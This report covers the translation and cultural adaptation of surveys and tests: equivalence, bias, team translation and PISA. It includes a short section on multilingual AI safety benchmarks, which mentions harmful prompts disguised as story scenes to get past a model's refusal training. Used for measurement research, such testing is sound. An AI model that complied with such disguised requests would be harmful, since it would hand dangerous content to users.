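# Translation and cultural adaptation of surveys and tests, and what they imply for multilingual AI safety work

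## Translation, adaptation and equivalence

Survey researchers and psychologists often take a questionnaire or test that works in one language, make a version of it in another, and compare the results from speakers of each. *Translating Tests* (van de Vijver and Hambleton, 1996) gives the example of the 1995 Third International Mathematics and Science Study, which covered over 40 countries and used tests in over 30 languages. More recently, researchers who test the safety of AI language models have begun similar work, making versions of their test prompts, many of them first written in English, in the other languages in which people use the models.

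In each case, somebody has to choose words in the new language. Somebody also has to check whether the new version measures what the original did, because even a correct translation may not.

### One word on a health scale

Many surveys ask people to rate their own health, because the answers predict illness and death. One common scale, which survey researchers call unbalanced, offers "excellent, very good, good, fair, poor". Another, which is balanced, offers "very good, good, fair, poor, very poor". "Fair" is the second-worst answer on the first scale and the midpoint of the second. A translator therefore needs a word that has the right dictionary meaning and is also the right distance in meaning from the answers on either side of it.

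The chapter *Examining Translation and Respondents' Use of Response Scales in 3MC Surveys* compared answers to this question from five surveys in China, Germany, Sweden and the United States. The surveys translated "fair" inconsistently on the unbalanced scale, which produced different distributions of answers and made the data less comparable. Mohler, Dorer and colleagues report this in *Overview* (2016), the translation chapter of the online Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines hosted by the University of Michigan.

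The word "fair" also caused difficulty in a study of 214,028 schoolchildren, mostly in Europe, who chose between "excellent", "good", "fair" and "poor". Schnohr, Gobina and colleagues (2016), in *Semantics bias in cross-national comparative analyses*, found that the share choosing "fair" ranged from 3.1% in Macedonia to 19.9% in Latvia. They asked the study's lead researchers in each country about the tone of their own word for "fair". The researchers described it as negative in 25 of 44 replies, positive in 10 and neutral in 9. The word's tone had no significant association with a country's cultural grouping or economic level.

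Some of that spread may be real, since Latvian adolescents may feel less healthy than Macedonian ones. Schnohr and colleagues report no test of whether the slant of a country's word predicts how many children choose it. An experiment within one language avoids this problem. In *Excellent, very good, fair*, Neuert, Meitinger and Behr (2026) randomly gave 1,710 members of a German online panel one of four German answer scales used in major surveys. "Mittelmäßig", a German word for "fair", was fourth of five options on one scale and third on another. People who saw the unbalanced scale rated their health more positively than those who saw the balanced ones, although both groups had similar aspects of health in mind. Because the scales were assigned at random, a real difference in health between the groups is unlikely to explain this result. The experiment varied whole scales rather than a single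 word, so it shows the effect of the answer options as a set.

### Versions, constructs and equivalence

The health question is a very short *instrument*, which is a fixed set of items with rules for scoring the answers, such as a questionnaire, test or benchmark. The instrument in its original language is the *source version*, and the one researchers make from it for another language or country is the *target version*. The *construct* is what the instrument is meant to measure, such as depression, reading ability or general health. Researchers can't observe a construct directly, so they infer it from the answers.

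*Equivalence* is the degree to which two versions measure the same construct in the same way, so that their scores can be compared. Two versions can each work well in their own population without being equivalent. Hambleton (2002), in *Adapting Achievement Tests into Multiple Languages for International Assessments*, gives the example of tests translated from English into German. German words are longer and take longer to read, so German pupils given the same time limit work under slightly more time pressure. The German test may be valid for ranking German pupils, but a comparison with English-speaking pupils puts the German pupils at a disadvantage.

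It follows that equivalence belongs to a comparison and not to an instrument. Van de Vijver and Tanzer (1997), in *Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Assessment*, note that a test may mislead when researchers compare Germans with Japanese and cause no trouble when they compare Germans with Danes. They distinguish three levels:

- *Construct equivalence*: the instrument measures the same construct in each group, though the scores may not be on a common scale.
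- *Measurement unit equivalence*: the scores also have the same unit but start from different zero points, like temperatures in Kelvin and Celsius. Researchers can compare differences within groups, for example the gap between men and women in two countries, but they cannot compare the countries' averages unless they know the offset, which they rarely do.
- *Scalar equivalence*: unit and zero point are both the same, and averages are directly comparable.

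Any claim that one country scores higher than another relies on scalar equivalence, the hardest level of equivalence to reach. Statisticians call tests for these levels measurement invariance tests.

### Two uses of the word "adaptation"

*Translation*, in the narrow sense, means choosing words in the target language that keep the linguistic meaning of the source. *Adaptation* has two established but conflicting meanings.

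The International Test Commission (ITC), which issues guidelines on testing, uses "adaptation" in a broad sense that includes translation. Hambleton, who chaired the committee behind its guidelines on the subject, writes that researchers now prefer "test adaptation" to "test translation" because they also have to decide how to keep the test's psychological meaning, whether to change its format or instructions, and how to gather evidence that the result is valid. The *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017) are similarly broad. Three of the 18 guidelines deal with preconditions, five with developing the test, and ten with confirmation, administration, scoring and interpretation, and documentation. *Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Research* (He & van de Vijver, 2012) links the new term to a change in how psychologists see the work. They once treated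 it as linguistic and now expect whoever does it to know the target culture as well.

The Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines instead separate "asking the same questions and translating" from "asking different questions", and reserve the word "adaptation" for the latter. Mohler, Dorer and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptation*, define it as deliberately modifying a question to create a new one. Behr, Braun and Dorer (2016), in *Measurement Instruments in Cross-National Surveys*, written for the German social science institute GESIS, make much the same distinction. Their typical example of a different question is one about education, whose wording can stay the same everywhere but whose answer categories have to match each country's schools and degrees.

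In practice, translation and adaptation overlap. An American question about being able to walk "several blocks" has no good literal translation in most of Europe, and a translator who replaces the phrase with a distance in metres also changes the content of the question. Mohler and colleagues concede that translation needs and adaptation needs cannot always be separated, and advise the people responsible for each to work closely together.

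From here on, this report uses "adaptation" in the ITC's broad sense, which covers all the work of moving an instrument to another language and culture, including changing its content and checking that it still measures the same thing. Where the report contrasts adaptation with translation, "adaptation" means only the deliberate changes to content or format.

### Construct, method and item bias

*Bias*, the opposite of equivalence, exists when differences in scores do not correspond to differences in the construct. Whether a question is biased depends on what researchers conclude from the answers. Van de Vijver and Tanzer give the example of the test question "What is the capital of Poland?" It works in every country as a test of whether pupils know that fact, but as a measure of general geographical knowledge it favours pupils in central Europe over pupils in Australia.

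Van de Vijver, with Leung and other colleagues, sorted bias in the 1990s according to where it enters the comparison.

*Construct bias* occurs when the construct being measured differs between groups. Filial piety, the quality of being a good son or daughter, involves more obligations in China than in most Western countries, including financial support for parents in old age. A questionnaire based on the Western concept would miss some of these obligations, while one based on the Chinese concept would include items that Western respondents barely associate with filial piety. Van de Vijver and Tanzer suggest that researchers can still compare the behaviours common to both groups if they acknowledge that the measure is incomplete for the Chinese group.

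*Method bias* arises from who takes part in a study, how the researchers administer the instrument, and what form the questions and answers take. In a 1979 study, Robert Serpell asked British and Zambian children to reproduce a pattern in several materials. The British children scored higher with pencil and paper, and the Zambian children scored higher with iron wire, which boys in Zambia commonly use to make models as a pastime. Which group appeared better at copying patterns therefore depended on the material.

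*Item bias*, also called differential item functioning, affects single questions. An item is biased if people from different groups who have the same level of the construct have different chances of giving a certain answer. Bad translation is one cause, but an accurately translated item can also be biased. He and van de Vijver cite a questionnaire on the tendency to present oneself in a good light, in which respondents say whether they always check the safety of their car before a long trip. This item does not apply to most college students in developing countries.

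Researchers can find item bias more easily than construct or method bias because they can test for it statistically with data they already have. Van de Vijver and Hambleton point out that the other two kinds require more data, such as local surveys of how people understand the concept or a second measurement by another method. This can tempt researchers to check only the items. The usual checks compare people from different groups who have the same total score and look for items they still answer differently. If the whole procedure shifts every answer in one direction, the totals shift too and no single item stands out. Van de Vijver and Tanzer therefore warn that finding no item bias does not rule out construct or method bias.

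Self-rated health shows another limit of these checks. It is usually measured with one question, so there is no total score to compare the item with. The comparison of five surveys instead had to link people's answers to separate health scores.

### Applying, adapting or assembling an instrument

According to van de Vijver and Hambleton, a researcher who wants to use an existing instrument in a new language has three options, and the choice depends on which biases are likely.

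The researcher can *apply* the instrument, which means translating it closely and changing nothing else. This option, which He and van de Vijver call "adoption", is cheap, simple and the most common choice. It is also the only option that lets researchers compare total scores directly with ordinary statistics, but that comparison is sound only if every kind of bias is absent. Someone who applies an instrument therefore assumes that the construct and the procedure suit the new group, and at most checks the items.

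The researcher can *adapt* a survey or test, in the narrower sense of the word, by translating some items closely and changing, dropping or adding others. When van de Vijver and a colleague took a questionnaire on coping with stress to the Sahel, they left out an item about watching more television than usual because the area had no electricity. The State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, a widely used measure of anxiety, exists in more than 40 languages, and its versions depart from the English wherever a literal translation would not capture anxiety properly. Because respondents in different countries then answer different sets of questions, their total scores are not directly comparable. Statistical models can place people on a common scale using the items that all versions share, known as the anchor, but this does not work when few items are shared.

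The researcher can also *assemble* a new instrument. Psychologists in Hong Kong and mainland China did so when they judged that even an adapted Western personality test would miss dimensions that matter in Chinese culture. Their Chinese Personality Assessment Inventory includes "face" and "harmony". A new instrument can fit its population closely, but researchers can't compare its scores with those from the old one. They can still examine whether the two measure the same construct by checking whether each correlates with other measures in the expected way.

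He and van de Vijver conclude that local validity and comparability across cultures can be incompatible goals. Survey methodologists sometimes favor comparability. Behr and colleagues argue that, at least for comparison, asking the same imperfect question everywhere can be less harmful than letting individual countries improve it on their own initiative. Hambleton describes an international mathematics assessment in which translators in one country simplified the language by a grade level so that the items would test only mathematics. Pupils there took an easier test than pupils elsewhere, so their results could not be meaningfully compared with those of other countries. This is a reason to avoid uncoordinated, unrecorded changes. It is not a reason to keep the same wording when a question makes no sense in the target country, since the answers would not be worth comparing.

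### Safety benchmarks

A *safety benchmark* is an instrument whose items are prompts, whose respondent is a language model, and whose construct is how safely the model behaves. Most of the prompts are requests for something the model should not provide, such as instructions for building a weapon or a message designed to harass someone. Some requests are open, while others are disguised, for example as a scene in a story, to get past the model's training to refuse. The testers send every prompt to the model and record the responses.

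Testers then have to decide which responses are unsafe. Human raters can do this using written criteria, but one round of testing may produce thousands of responses, so many testers use a *model judge*, a second language model with instructions on what counts as harmful. The usual summary figure is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful prompts that the model answers unsafely. A model that answers 30 of 200 harmful prompts unsafely has an attack success rate of 15%. A lower rate means a safer model on that benchmark.

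If the testers translate the 200 prompts into Swahili and the rate rises to 25%, concluding that the model is less safe in Swahili assumes scalar equivalence between the two sets of prompts, as a comparison of national health averages does. All three kinds of bias could undermine that assumption. Safety may include different harms for the model's users in East Africa, some of which the English set leaves out. The model judge may be less accurate in Swahili than in English and mark harmless responses as unsafe. A slang name for a drug, translated word for word, may no longer refer to a drug. A fall in the rate would be just as hard to interpret, since a model may fail to comply with a request only because it does not understand it.

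## What is changed when a question is adapted

Before anyone adapts a question for a new country, they need to know whether the construct it measures exists there in a comparable form. If it does, they can decide what to change. If they change a great deal, they have to ask whether it is still the same question, or whether to drop it or write a new one.

### Whether the construct exists

Under the International Test Commission's guideline PC-2, test developers should first judge whether the construct and the content of the items overlap enough between the two populations for the intended use of the scores. A clinic that wants to find depressed patients needs less overlap than a researcher who wants to rank countries by their average level of depression.

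Shona, a language of Zimbabwe, has no direct equivalents for "depression" and "anxiety", so a close translation of a Western questionnaire about either would have no natural word for its central idea. Patel, Abas and colleagues (2001), in *Depression in developing countries*, report that depressed patients in Zimbabwe most often complain of headaches, tiredness and other physical symptoms. When asked, most also describe emotional symptoms, but they tend to attribute their condition to *kufungisisa* ("thinking too much"), a supernatural cause or social pressures.

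Researchers in Harare therefore built a questionnaire from the expressions that patients used. They interviewed 110 patients with obvious psychiatric problems and collected 47 local idioms of distress, according to *Prevalence and Correlates of Common Mental Disorders among Mothers of Young Children*, a Tanzanian study that later used the questionnaire. They added items from a World Health Organization (WHO) screening questionnaire. *The Shona Symptom Questionnaire* (1997) describes the next steps. The researchers gave a 56-item draft to 302 people attending primary care, and classified 100 of them as having a mental disorder because the care provider's judgment matched the result of a psychiatric interview. They then picked 14 items using discriminant analysis, a statistical method for finding the items that best separate two groups.

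Seven of the 14 items, including sadness, tearfulness and poor sleep, also appear in the WHO questionnaire. The other seven are local, and include thinking too much. Respondents answer yes or no, and the score is the number of yes answers. The items vary together consistently, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.85 out of a maximum of 1. With a threshold of eight yes answers, the questionnaire identified 67% of the people with a disorder and correctly cleared 83% of those without one. FPR's *The Shona Symptom Questionnaire* (2019), a database entry on the instrument, gives figures of 82% and 70% for a threshold of six. The researchers chose the items and measured their accuracy on the same 302 people, which usually makes an instrument look more accurate than it is.

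The questionnaire still worked in a later validation in Zimbabwe, though with a different threshold. *Feasibility and Acceptability of a Task-Shifted Intervention to Enhance Adherence* reports that a threshold of nine or more yes answers detected 84% of people with depression or generalised anxiety and correctly ruled out 73% of those without either. In the same validation, the PHQ-9, an internationally used depression questionnaire based on American diagnostic criteria, detected 85% of people with depression and correctly ruled out 69% of those without it. The two questionnaires were tested against slightly different diagnoses, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they give no sign that the locally built questionnaire was much more accurate.

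Other evidence also suggests that the construct was less foreign than the vocabulary implied. Patel and his coauthors found the symptoms in the Shona items "remarkably similar" to those in Western instruments. The Shona and WHO questionnaires also classified more than 80% of primary care patients in the same way, though some of that agreement was to be expected because half of the Shona items are also in the WHO questionnaire. Patel and colleagues conclude that methods for identifying depression can work across cultures if researchers take care over "conceptual translation". The Zimbabwean work is good evidence that a language can lack a word for a construct whose symptoms its speakers recognise and report. Researchers there had to ask about the symptoms because translating the word "depression" would not have conveyed the construct.

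### Forms of adaptation and reasons for it

Mohler and colleagues list eight forms of adaptation in the Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines. They involve units and institutions, comprehension, conceptual coverage, norms of discourse, cultural sensibilities, the design of the questionnaire, vocabulary and grammar, and difficulty. Van de Vijver's shorter classification, in *Test Adaptations*, groups adaptations by the reason for the change, which may be conceptual, cultural, linguistic or related to measurement. Most of the eight forms fit under one of these four reasons, though not always neatly.

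The conceptual reason for adapting a question is that the source version covers only part of the construct in the new place. People with the same disease may report different symptoms in different countries, so a health survey can add local symptoms. The Shona items about thinking too much are an example.

Questions may be adapted for cultural reasons, such as differences in units, institutions and customs, even when the language stays the same. For example, the American phrase "several blocks" had to be replaced in Great Britain. Converting units exactly can make a question sound unnatural, as when "a hundred yards" becomes "Can you run 91.4 metres?" Currency is harder to adapt, because an amount converted at the official exchange rate may buy far more in one country than in another. Some surveys avoid this problem by asking about income relative to the country's median wage.

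When a question is about an institution, the right substitute depends on what the question is for. Mohler and colleagues suggest that a question about the head of state would name the president in the United States and the prime minister in the United Kingdom. That works if the researchers want opinions of whoever runs the government, but not if they mean the head of state literally, since in Britain that is the monarch. Some questions have no substitute, such as one about the minimum wage in a country that has no minimum wage.

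Local customs and sensibilities may require a change of content even when people would understand the original. In one part of the WISC-III, an intelligence test for children, the child has to notice what is missing from a picture. Where the original showed a person without a body part, the Japanese version shows an object without one of its parts. The task is the same, but the missing part may be easier or harder to spot in an object than in a person. The test's developers can find out only by trying the new pictures on children.

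The linguistic reasons for adapting a question are clearest where the target language can't reproduce the source. In Hebrew, the nearest equivalent of "disagree" is "no agree", and the word for "no" also serves as "neither" and "nor". A literal translation of "neither agree nor disagree" would therefore read something like "no agree, no no agree". The Hebrew questionnaires of the International Social Survey Programme, an annual survey of social attitudes, use "in the middle" instead. Swahili has a similar problem. A language can also lack a single word that a question needs. *Common mental health and emotional and behavioural disorders among adolescents*, a study in Zimbabwe, mentions a question about fidgeting, for which Shona has no equivalent term.

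Adapting a question can also mean changing its level of politeness. Korean honorifics depend on the age and status of the people talking, so an interviewer may have to word the same question differently for a student and for a grandmother. In languages whose written and spoken forms differ greatly, interviewers given a script in the written form have to turn it into speech as they go. Mohler and colleagues point out that researchers do not always count such changes as adaptation, in which case they are unlikely to record them.

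The remaining forms of adaptation are mostly meant to improve measurement. Researchers in Vietnam worried that respondents would not know how far 100 yards was, so they asked, "Can you run 100 yards or the distance of three light poles?" This keeps the original distance and adds a way to picture it, which helps as long as light poles are spaced about the same wherever the survey is used. Respondents may also be unfamiliar with rating scales, or with drawings of thermometers and ladders used as scales, in which case researchers can add an explanation or use another format.

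An adapted item in a test of ability should be as hard as the original, because the test measures how hard pupils find it. In a survey of opinions or behaviour, difficulty is only an obstacle to answering, so a team may simplify the vocabulary for people with little schooling.

According to *Test Adaptations*, a good adaptation integrates all four types. This can be difficult, because a change that solves one problem may create another. Replacing "neither agree nor disagree" with "in the middle" solves a linguistic problem in Hebrew, but it may create a measurement problem. "In the middle" may suggest a moderate opinion, while "neither agree nor disagree" also suits a person who has no opinion.

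### The two-litre bottle

An international project proposed a question that began "Can you lift a two-liter bottle of water or soda", and several countries objected. Mohler and colleagues record four objections: the usual bottle in those countries held 1.5 litres, it was unclear whether the bottle was glass or plastic, "soda" was not a familiar general term, and the translations would have to say that the bottle was full.

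Judging a possible change requires knowing what the question measures. The Washington Group (2020), which develops disability questions for censuses and surveys, explains what an almost identical question measures in its specifications for translators and interviewers. Raising a two-litre bottle from the waist to eye level takes strength and coordination in the arm and shoulder, and a hand that can grip and hold. A change is therefore harmless if it keeps the weight, the movement and the grip the same.

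Changing the bottle's size from two litres to 1.5 changes what the question measures. Two litres of water weigh two kilograms, so people in the countries that made this change would be judging a load a quarter lighter. Some who struggle with two kilograms would report no difficulty, and the country would look healthier than it is. If the question keeps two litres, the stated load stays the same, but respondents may answer about the bottle they have at home. The designers could use 1.5 litres everywhere, which restores a common load as long as people in every country know that size, but breaks the comparison with any earlier survey that used two litres. Or they could ask about "an object weighing two kilograms". That fixes the weight but doesn't specify the object's shape or how it would be gripped, and many people have a poor idea of what two kilograms feels like.

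The material matters for the same reason. A plastic bottle adds very little to the weight of the water, while a glass bottle of that size adds several hundred grams or more. Some respondents may also worry about dropping the glass. Adding the word "plastic" would make the load nearly the same everywhere, but it would also make the question stranger where people mostly buy drinks in glass.

"Soda" is the easiest of the four to adapt. A team can delete the word or replace it with the name of a local soft drink. Either edit changes the question's content but not the task, because water and soft drinks weigh almost the same.

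The last objection is only about wording. In English, "a bottle of water" means a bottle with water in it. Some of the other languages needed "a full bottle of water" or "a bottle full of water", because without the extra word a respondent might think of an empty bottle, which almost anyone can lift. But "full" also draws attention to the weight, and there was some concern in the project that the more explicit wording would change how people saw the task. Two respondents of equal strength, thinking of the same two kilograms, might then answer differently because only one of them had read the word "full". Only a test with respondents can show whether this happens, so this objection is the hardest to settle by discussion alone.

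The Washington Group reports that it chose the two-litre bottle after considerable testing in several countries and found it to be common universally. According to its *Development of Disability Measures for Surveys*, researchers tried out the question set that includes the bottle in six Asian countries, Canada, the United States and South Africa, and a group of mostly European countries also examined it. That is more testing than most survey questions get. But the objections Mohler and colleagues describe suggest that "universally" is too strong, since an object can be familiar in every country tested and come in a different size elsewhere.

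### Dropping the question or revising the source

A team that made all four changes to the bottle question would be asking about a full 1.5-litre plastic bottle of water. Mohler and colleagues advise discarding the original question when even its best adaptation has changed too much to count as equivalent, but they give no formula for deciding when that is.

*Emerging good practices for Translatability Assessment (TA) of Patient-Reported Outcome (PRO) measures* (Acquadro, Patrick and colleagues, 2018) recommends that, before anyone translates a draft health questionnaire, experienced reviewers rate each part for how hard it will be to translate, from 1 (no difficulty) to 4 (extreme difficulty). At level 2 the translator needs slightly different phrasing, and at level 3 a significant departure from the source. Level 4 is for taboo subjects and for concepts that the target language has no term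 for or that do not apply in the target culture. The developers should then express the concept in a completely different way or, if they can't, consider dropping it.

When several reviewers rate an item, the procedure averages their ratings, which can hide a serious problem in one language. If four reviewers, each working in a different language, rate an item 1, 1, 1 and 4, the average is 1.75. That looks like a minor difficulty, although the item is unusable in the fourth language. Developers therefore need to see the separate ratings.

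There is little evidence that such reviews work. Acquadro and colleagues found only one study, which applied the method retrospectively to a questionnaire on young people's weight and quality of life. The review found problems in 82% of the items that the developers had already dropped after testing. That is encouraging, but judging the method also requires knowing how many of the items kept after testing it would have flagged.

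Reviewing a draft is useful because the source can still change. Mohler and colleagues say the designers of the bottle question could have looked into bottle sizes, materials and the availability of bottled drinks while developing it, and that translation alone could not fix such problems afterwards. But Harkness and Schoua-Glusberg (1998) point out in *Questionnaires in Translation* that in European and international projects the source questionnaire is often final before translation begins. They describe two ways of working that avoid this.

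*Decentering*, which Werner and Campbell proposed in 1970, treats the source as a draft from which the team produces the source and target versions more or less simultaneously. When a phrase doesn't translate well, the team can change it in both languages instead of fitting one to the other. In the bottle example, the English version might lose "soda", gain "full" and name a size that shops sell in both countries. The method suits two languages, because a team can go back and forth over each item. With thirty languages, every change made for one may cause problems in several others. Decentering also rules out keeping an established question word for word, which researchers often want to do to compare new answers with old ones.

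*Advance translation* is less radical. Experienced translators and survey researchers translate a nearly final source questionnaire and report the problems they meet. The designers use these comments to improve and finalise the source before the real translation starts. Keeping one source version makes the method practical for large projects, but the translators find only the problems that arise in the languages they translate into.

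Question writers can build some adaptations into the source questionnaire. The International Social Survey Programme marks places in its English questionnaires where each country has to insert its own institutions or school-leaving age. A question on national pride can read "How proud are you to be [nationality]?" A question about starchy foods can keep the general term and let each country fill in the examples, such as "potato, bread" in one and "rice, pasta, chapatti" in another.

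### Local fit and comparability

Even with a well-prepared source, the wording that suits one country best sometimes differs from the wording used in the others. For surveys that aim to ask everyone the same questions, Mohler and colleagues' rule is to make a substantive change only if comparable measurement requires it or to avoid another important negative consequence. Under this rule, a country may write "full bottle" because some of its respondents might otherwise imagine an empty one, but it may not switch to 1.5 litres on its own just because local shops sell that size.

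A team can apply the rule only if it knows what each question is supposed to measure. Harkness and Schoua-Glusberg complain that translators are often not told. Translators are generally expected to stay close to the source, but a close translation can lose the designers' intended meaning, and researchers hesitate to depart from the wording without a record of that meaning. The Washington Group's note on why its question mentions a bottle is the kind of record Harkness and Schoua-Glusberg wanted.

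Keeping the same words does not guarantee comparability, as the Washington Group acknowledges in its guidance on cognitive testing. Surveys can also mix shared items with local ones, but Harkness and Schoua-Glusberg report that multinational surveys have rarely done this, because researchers do not know how to establish that different local items are equivalent. Builders of AI safety benchmarks face a similar choice when they give some prompts local content.

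The problem is smaller when researchers compare people within one population, as in a clinical trial. A planned trial of a church-based therapy in Zambia will use the Shona Symptom Questionnaire for its main outcome and the PHQ-9 for a secondary one. The protocol, *Church-based problem-solving therapy for adolescent girls and young women*, justifies the Shona questionnaire by its cultural fit with Zimbabwean and similar southern African patients, and the PHQ-9 partly by its global recognition. The Shona questionnaire has now become a source version itself. Its local idioms came from patients in Harare, and whether they fit young women in Zambia is again a question of construct overlap.

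An adapted question is a new question, so Mohler and colleagues advise testing it on members of the target population before the survey starts. They admit that little has been published on how to adapt survey questions, so teams may have to rely on common sense and best guesses. They also want teams to publish each change and the reason for it. An analyst who finds that people in one country have unusual trouble lifting a bottle can then check what kind of bottle they were asked about.

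## Team translation and the skills it requires

Adapting a question well takes knowledge that one translator is unlikely to have, such as what the designers want to measure and how people in the target country talk about the subject. Many survey organisations therefore give the work to a team. The best-known team procedure is TRAPD (translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation), which the survey methodologist Janet Harkness described in 2003. Mohler and colleagues recommend it in the Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines and take many of their examples from the European Social Survey, a large cross-national survey that uses it.

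### The five steps

In the translation step, two or more translators independently write a draft of the questionnaire in the target language. Each also keeps notes on problems in the source text, adaptations that may be necessary and the reasons for difficult choices. A few keywords are enough for each note. If a country needs several languages, every translator works from the source, so a Catalan version of an English questionnaire is translated from the English even if a Spanish version is ready first.

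The review takes place in one or more meetings, where the translators, a senior reviewer and people who know the subject and questionnaire design go through both drafts question by question. They can pick one draft, combine the two or write something new. Mohler and colleagues tell teams to expect many changes at this point, and they consider people who take criticism of their work badly to be poor candidates for a review. Talking the questions through also helps with questionnaires that interviewers will read aloud, because a phrase that looks fine on paper may sound stilted in speech. The senior reviewer has to manage the time, since a team can easily spend most of it on the early questions. The review should end with a single version and a list of anything the team could not resolve.

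In adjudication, one or more people decide whether the reviewed translation is ready for testing. An adjudicator who knows both languages, the study and survey design can take part in the review, but should preferably sign off on another day to leave time for a last check. An adjudicator without those skills works with consultants to check that the right people took part and kept records, and can ask the reviewers to list the hardest problems and explain examples.

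Pretesting means trying the translation on members of the target population, for instance by interviewing them about how they understood the questions. The team then revises the translation and the adjudicator signs off again. Before the survey starts, someone also checks the final version against the source for omitted questions, wrong instructions and reversed answer scales. These are often copying mistakes rather than translation mistakes. Mohler and colleagues prefer a copyeditor who did not write the text, because people overlook mistakes in a text they know well.

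Documentation accompanies the other four steps. The reviewers use the translators' notes, and the adjudicator uses the reviewers' notes. The records also let a team reopen an earlier decision without starting again, as when a question goes back to the reviewers after a pretest. A team that can't agree on what a source question means can ask the project's international coordinator, whose answer may clear up the same ambiguity for all the other countries.

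### Parallel and split translation

In *parallel* translation, each translator translates the whole questionnaire, mainly so that reviewers can compare the drafts. A team with only one draft tends to polish its wording, and a second draft shows them that other wordings are possible. Comparing drafts also makes it easier to notice misreadings, oversights and words used only in a translator's own region.

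In *split* translation, each translator takes only part of the questionnaire, which saves time and money. Mohler and colleagues recommend dealing out the pages like playing cards, so that everyone works on every topic and can contribute to the review. They also suggest giving the translators a few pages in common, to show whether their approaches differ. New teams should use parallel translation if they can. Split translation suits experienced teams, long questionnaires, and cases such as a Spanish version for people from many countries, which may need four or five translators from different regions.

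Split translation makes it harder to keep wording consistent. Three translators may refer to someone's paid work with three different words, their language's equivalents of "employment", "job" and "profession". Each word is acceptable, so the reviewers may not discuss any of them. Search-and-replace will not reliably fix this, because one English word, such as "government", may need different translations depending on what it refers to.

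### One question in Karen and Vietnamese

Most published accounts of TRAPD come from large, well-funded surveys. Vujcich, Roberts and colleagues (2021), in *Translating best practice into real practice*, describe its use on a modest budget. They translated an English survey on sexual health and blood-borne viruses for migrants in Australia into Khmer, Karen, Vietnamese and Traditional Chinese. One question asked whether there is "non-traditional medication" that lets people with HIV live a normal life. Both "HIV" and "non-traditional medication" were hard to translate.

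The researchers sent the survey to two accredited translation companies with notes on individual items. The notes explained that "non-traditional medication" meant pharmaceuticals, not herbal or alternative medicines, and that a "normal life" meant doing everyday things without being held back by HIV. One Karen translator gave the full name for "HIV", human immunodeficiency virus, and the other used only the abbreviation.

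A Karen-speaking social worker then reviewed the two translations while a researcher took notes. The full name was chosen, and three Karen speakers pretested the survey by filling it in and discussing it. Two had no comments. The third, who had experience with translation, said many people would not understand the full name and proposed spelling out the sound of "HIV" in Karen script, as the survey already did for syphilis and chlamydia. The researchers adopted the suggestion. They later published the competing translations of every item in all four languages so other researchers can check the choices.

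The wording chosen in the review was therefore rejected after the pretest, though the only evidence against it was one person's opinion about what other people would understand. Asking a larger group of Karen speakers what the term meant to them would have been a better test.

In Vietnamese, the difficult phrase was "non-traditional medication". The reviewer preferred one of the two translations as a whole but gave no reasons, so there was nothing to adjudicate and the translation went straight to a pretest with 20 people. It contained *thuốc phi truyền thống*, a literal translation of "non-traditional medicine", even though the translators had received the note about pharmaceuticals. Participants said *thuốc Tây*, "Western medicine", would be easier to understand, so the researchers switched to it.

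The project also shows how often two translators disagree. For 42 of the survey's 51 questions, the two translations differed in all four languages. Many of the differences were harmless, such as a formal or an informal "you" in Chinese, but some were serious. One Khmer translator turned "someone you are in a committed relationship with" into someone you have broken up with, and a "casual" sex partner into an "unprotected" one. The other Khmer translation was right in both places, so the reviewer could choose it.

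Choosing between two translations does not work if both are wrong. For chlamydia, one Vietnamese translator wrote a general term for venereal disease and the other wrote "gonorrhoea (chlamydia bacteria)", so the reviewer had to supply a third term. A review also cannot catch mistakes that people make afterwards. The Karen pretest showed that one item was missing the word for "not", apparently because someone left it out when copying the approved translations into the questionnaire.

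### Translation in PISA

The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) uses a related procedure on a much larger scale. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs PISA, which tests the reading, mathematics and science skills of 15-year-olds. The 2025 edition has data from 91 countries and economies, according to the OECD's *Reader's guide*.

PISA's tests have two source versions, one in English and one in French. For the 2029 edition, the linguistic contractor cApStAn (2026) will produce the French version in parallel with the English one. As with advance translation, writers can still change the English if a sentence is hard to translate into French. The French version also gives national translators a second statement of what each item means, which helps when the English is ambiguous.

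Each country then makes two independent translations from the source versions, and a third person reconciles them into one. After that, the translation is checked from outside the country. The OECD reports that in PISA 2022, the international consortium appointed and trained verifiers who compared every national version with the English source, the French source or both. The verifiers were native speakers of the country's language of instruction and knew about education systems. Under the current rules, a translation referee also examines the verifiers' recommendations.

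National teams have limited freedom to adapt questionnaires and tests. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Technical Standards* (2025) require them to agree on any questionnaire change with the international contractors, and to document every test change for the contractors to validate. These rules would probably have exposed the simplified wording in the mathematics assessment that Hambleton describes.

The standards require the outside check only for languages in which more than 10% of a country's target population takes the test. Versions for small linguistic minorities can therefore go without it, even though competent translators may be hardest to find for those languages.

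cApStAn verified more than 24 million words in 52 languages for PISA 2025. For PISA 2029, it plans to add automated translations to the double-translation design and collect data on how useful the national teams find them.

### What the team has to know

The *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* define an expert as a person or team with enough combined knowledge of the languages, the cultures, the content of the test and the general principles of testing, so a team can qualify even if none of its members would alone. The guidelines warn against relying on translators who know the target language but not the target culture. Somebody who left a country as a child may write its language fluently but not know what its schools call their diplomas or what size bottles its shops sell.

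In their chapter on adaptation, Mohler and colleagues say the team should know about adaptation needs in general, the types of adaptation, the usual strategies for adapting, what comparable measurement requires, the languages involved and the relevant cultures. They want at least two people for each location, and the same people may do both translation and adaptation if they have the skills.

Only one of the six skills is proficiency in the languages. Mohler and colleagues say translators are trained to think across cultures and are good first choices for spotting adaptation problems. But they don't expect translators to understand all the measurement factors involved. Translators may also be out of touch with how interviews go in practice and with the everyday speech of the people who will answer.

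In one version of a European Social Survey question about "herbal remedies", a translator used the technical term "phytotherapy". An independent assessor judged the translation correct, but most respondents probably would not have understood the term. Both the translator and the assessor knew the language but did not pay enough attention to the people answering.

The Karen reviewer in Australia made a different kind of mistake, preferring a translation of "sexual activities" that meant "sex among men and women". Vujcich, who was adjudicating, rejected it because the survey was supposed to cover all sexual relationships, not just heterosexual ones. The reviewer also wanted to call a condom "the cover of this", which is less offensive in Karen than "the cover of the penis". After talking to the reviewer, Vujcich chose the blunter phrase because more people would understand it. The team needed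 both the reviewer's knowledge of how each phrase would sound and the researchers' knowledge of what the question was for.

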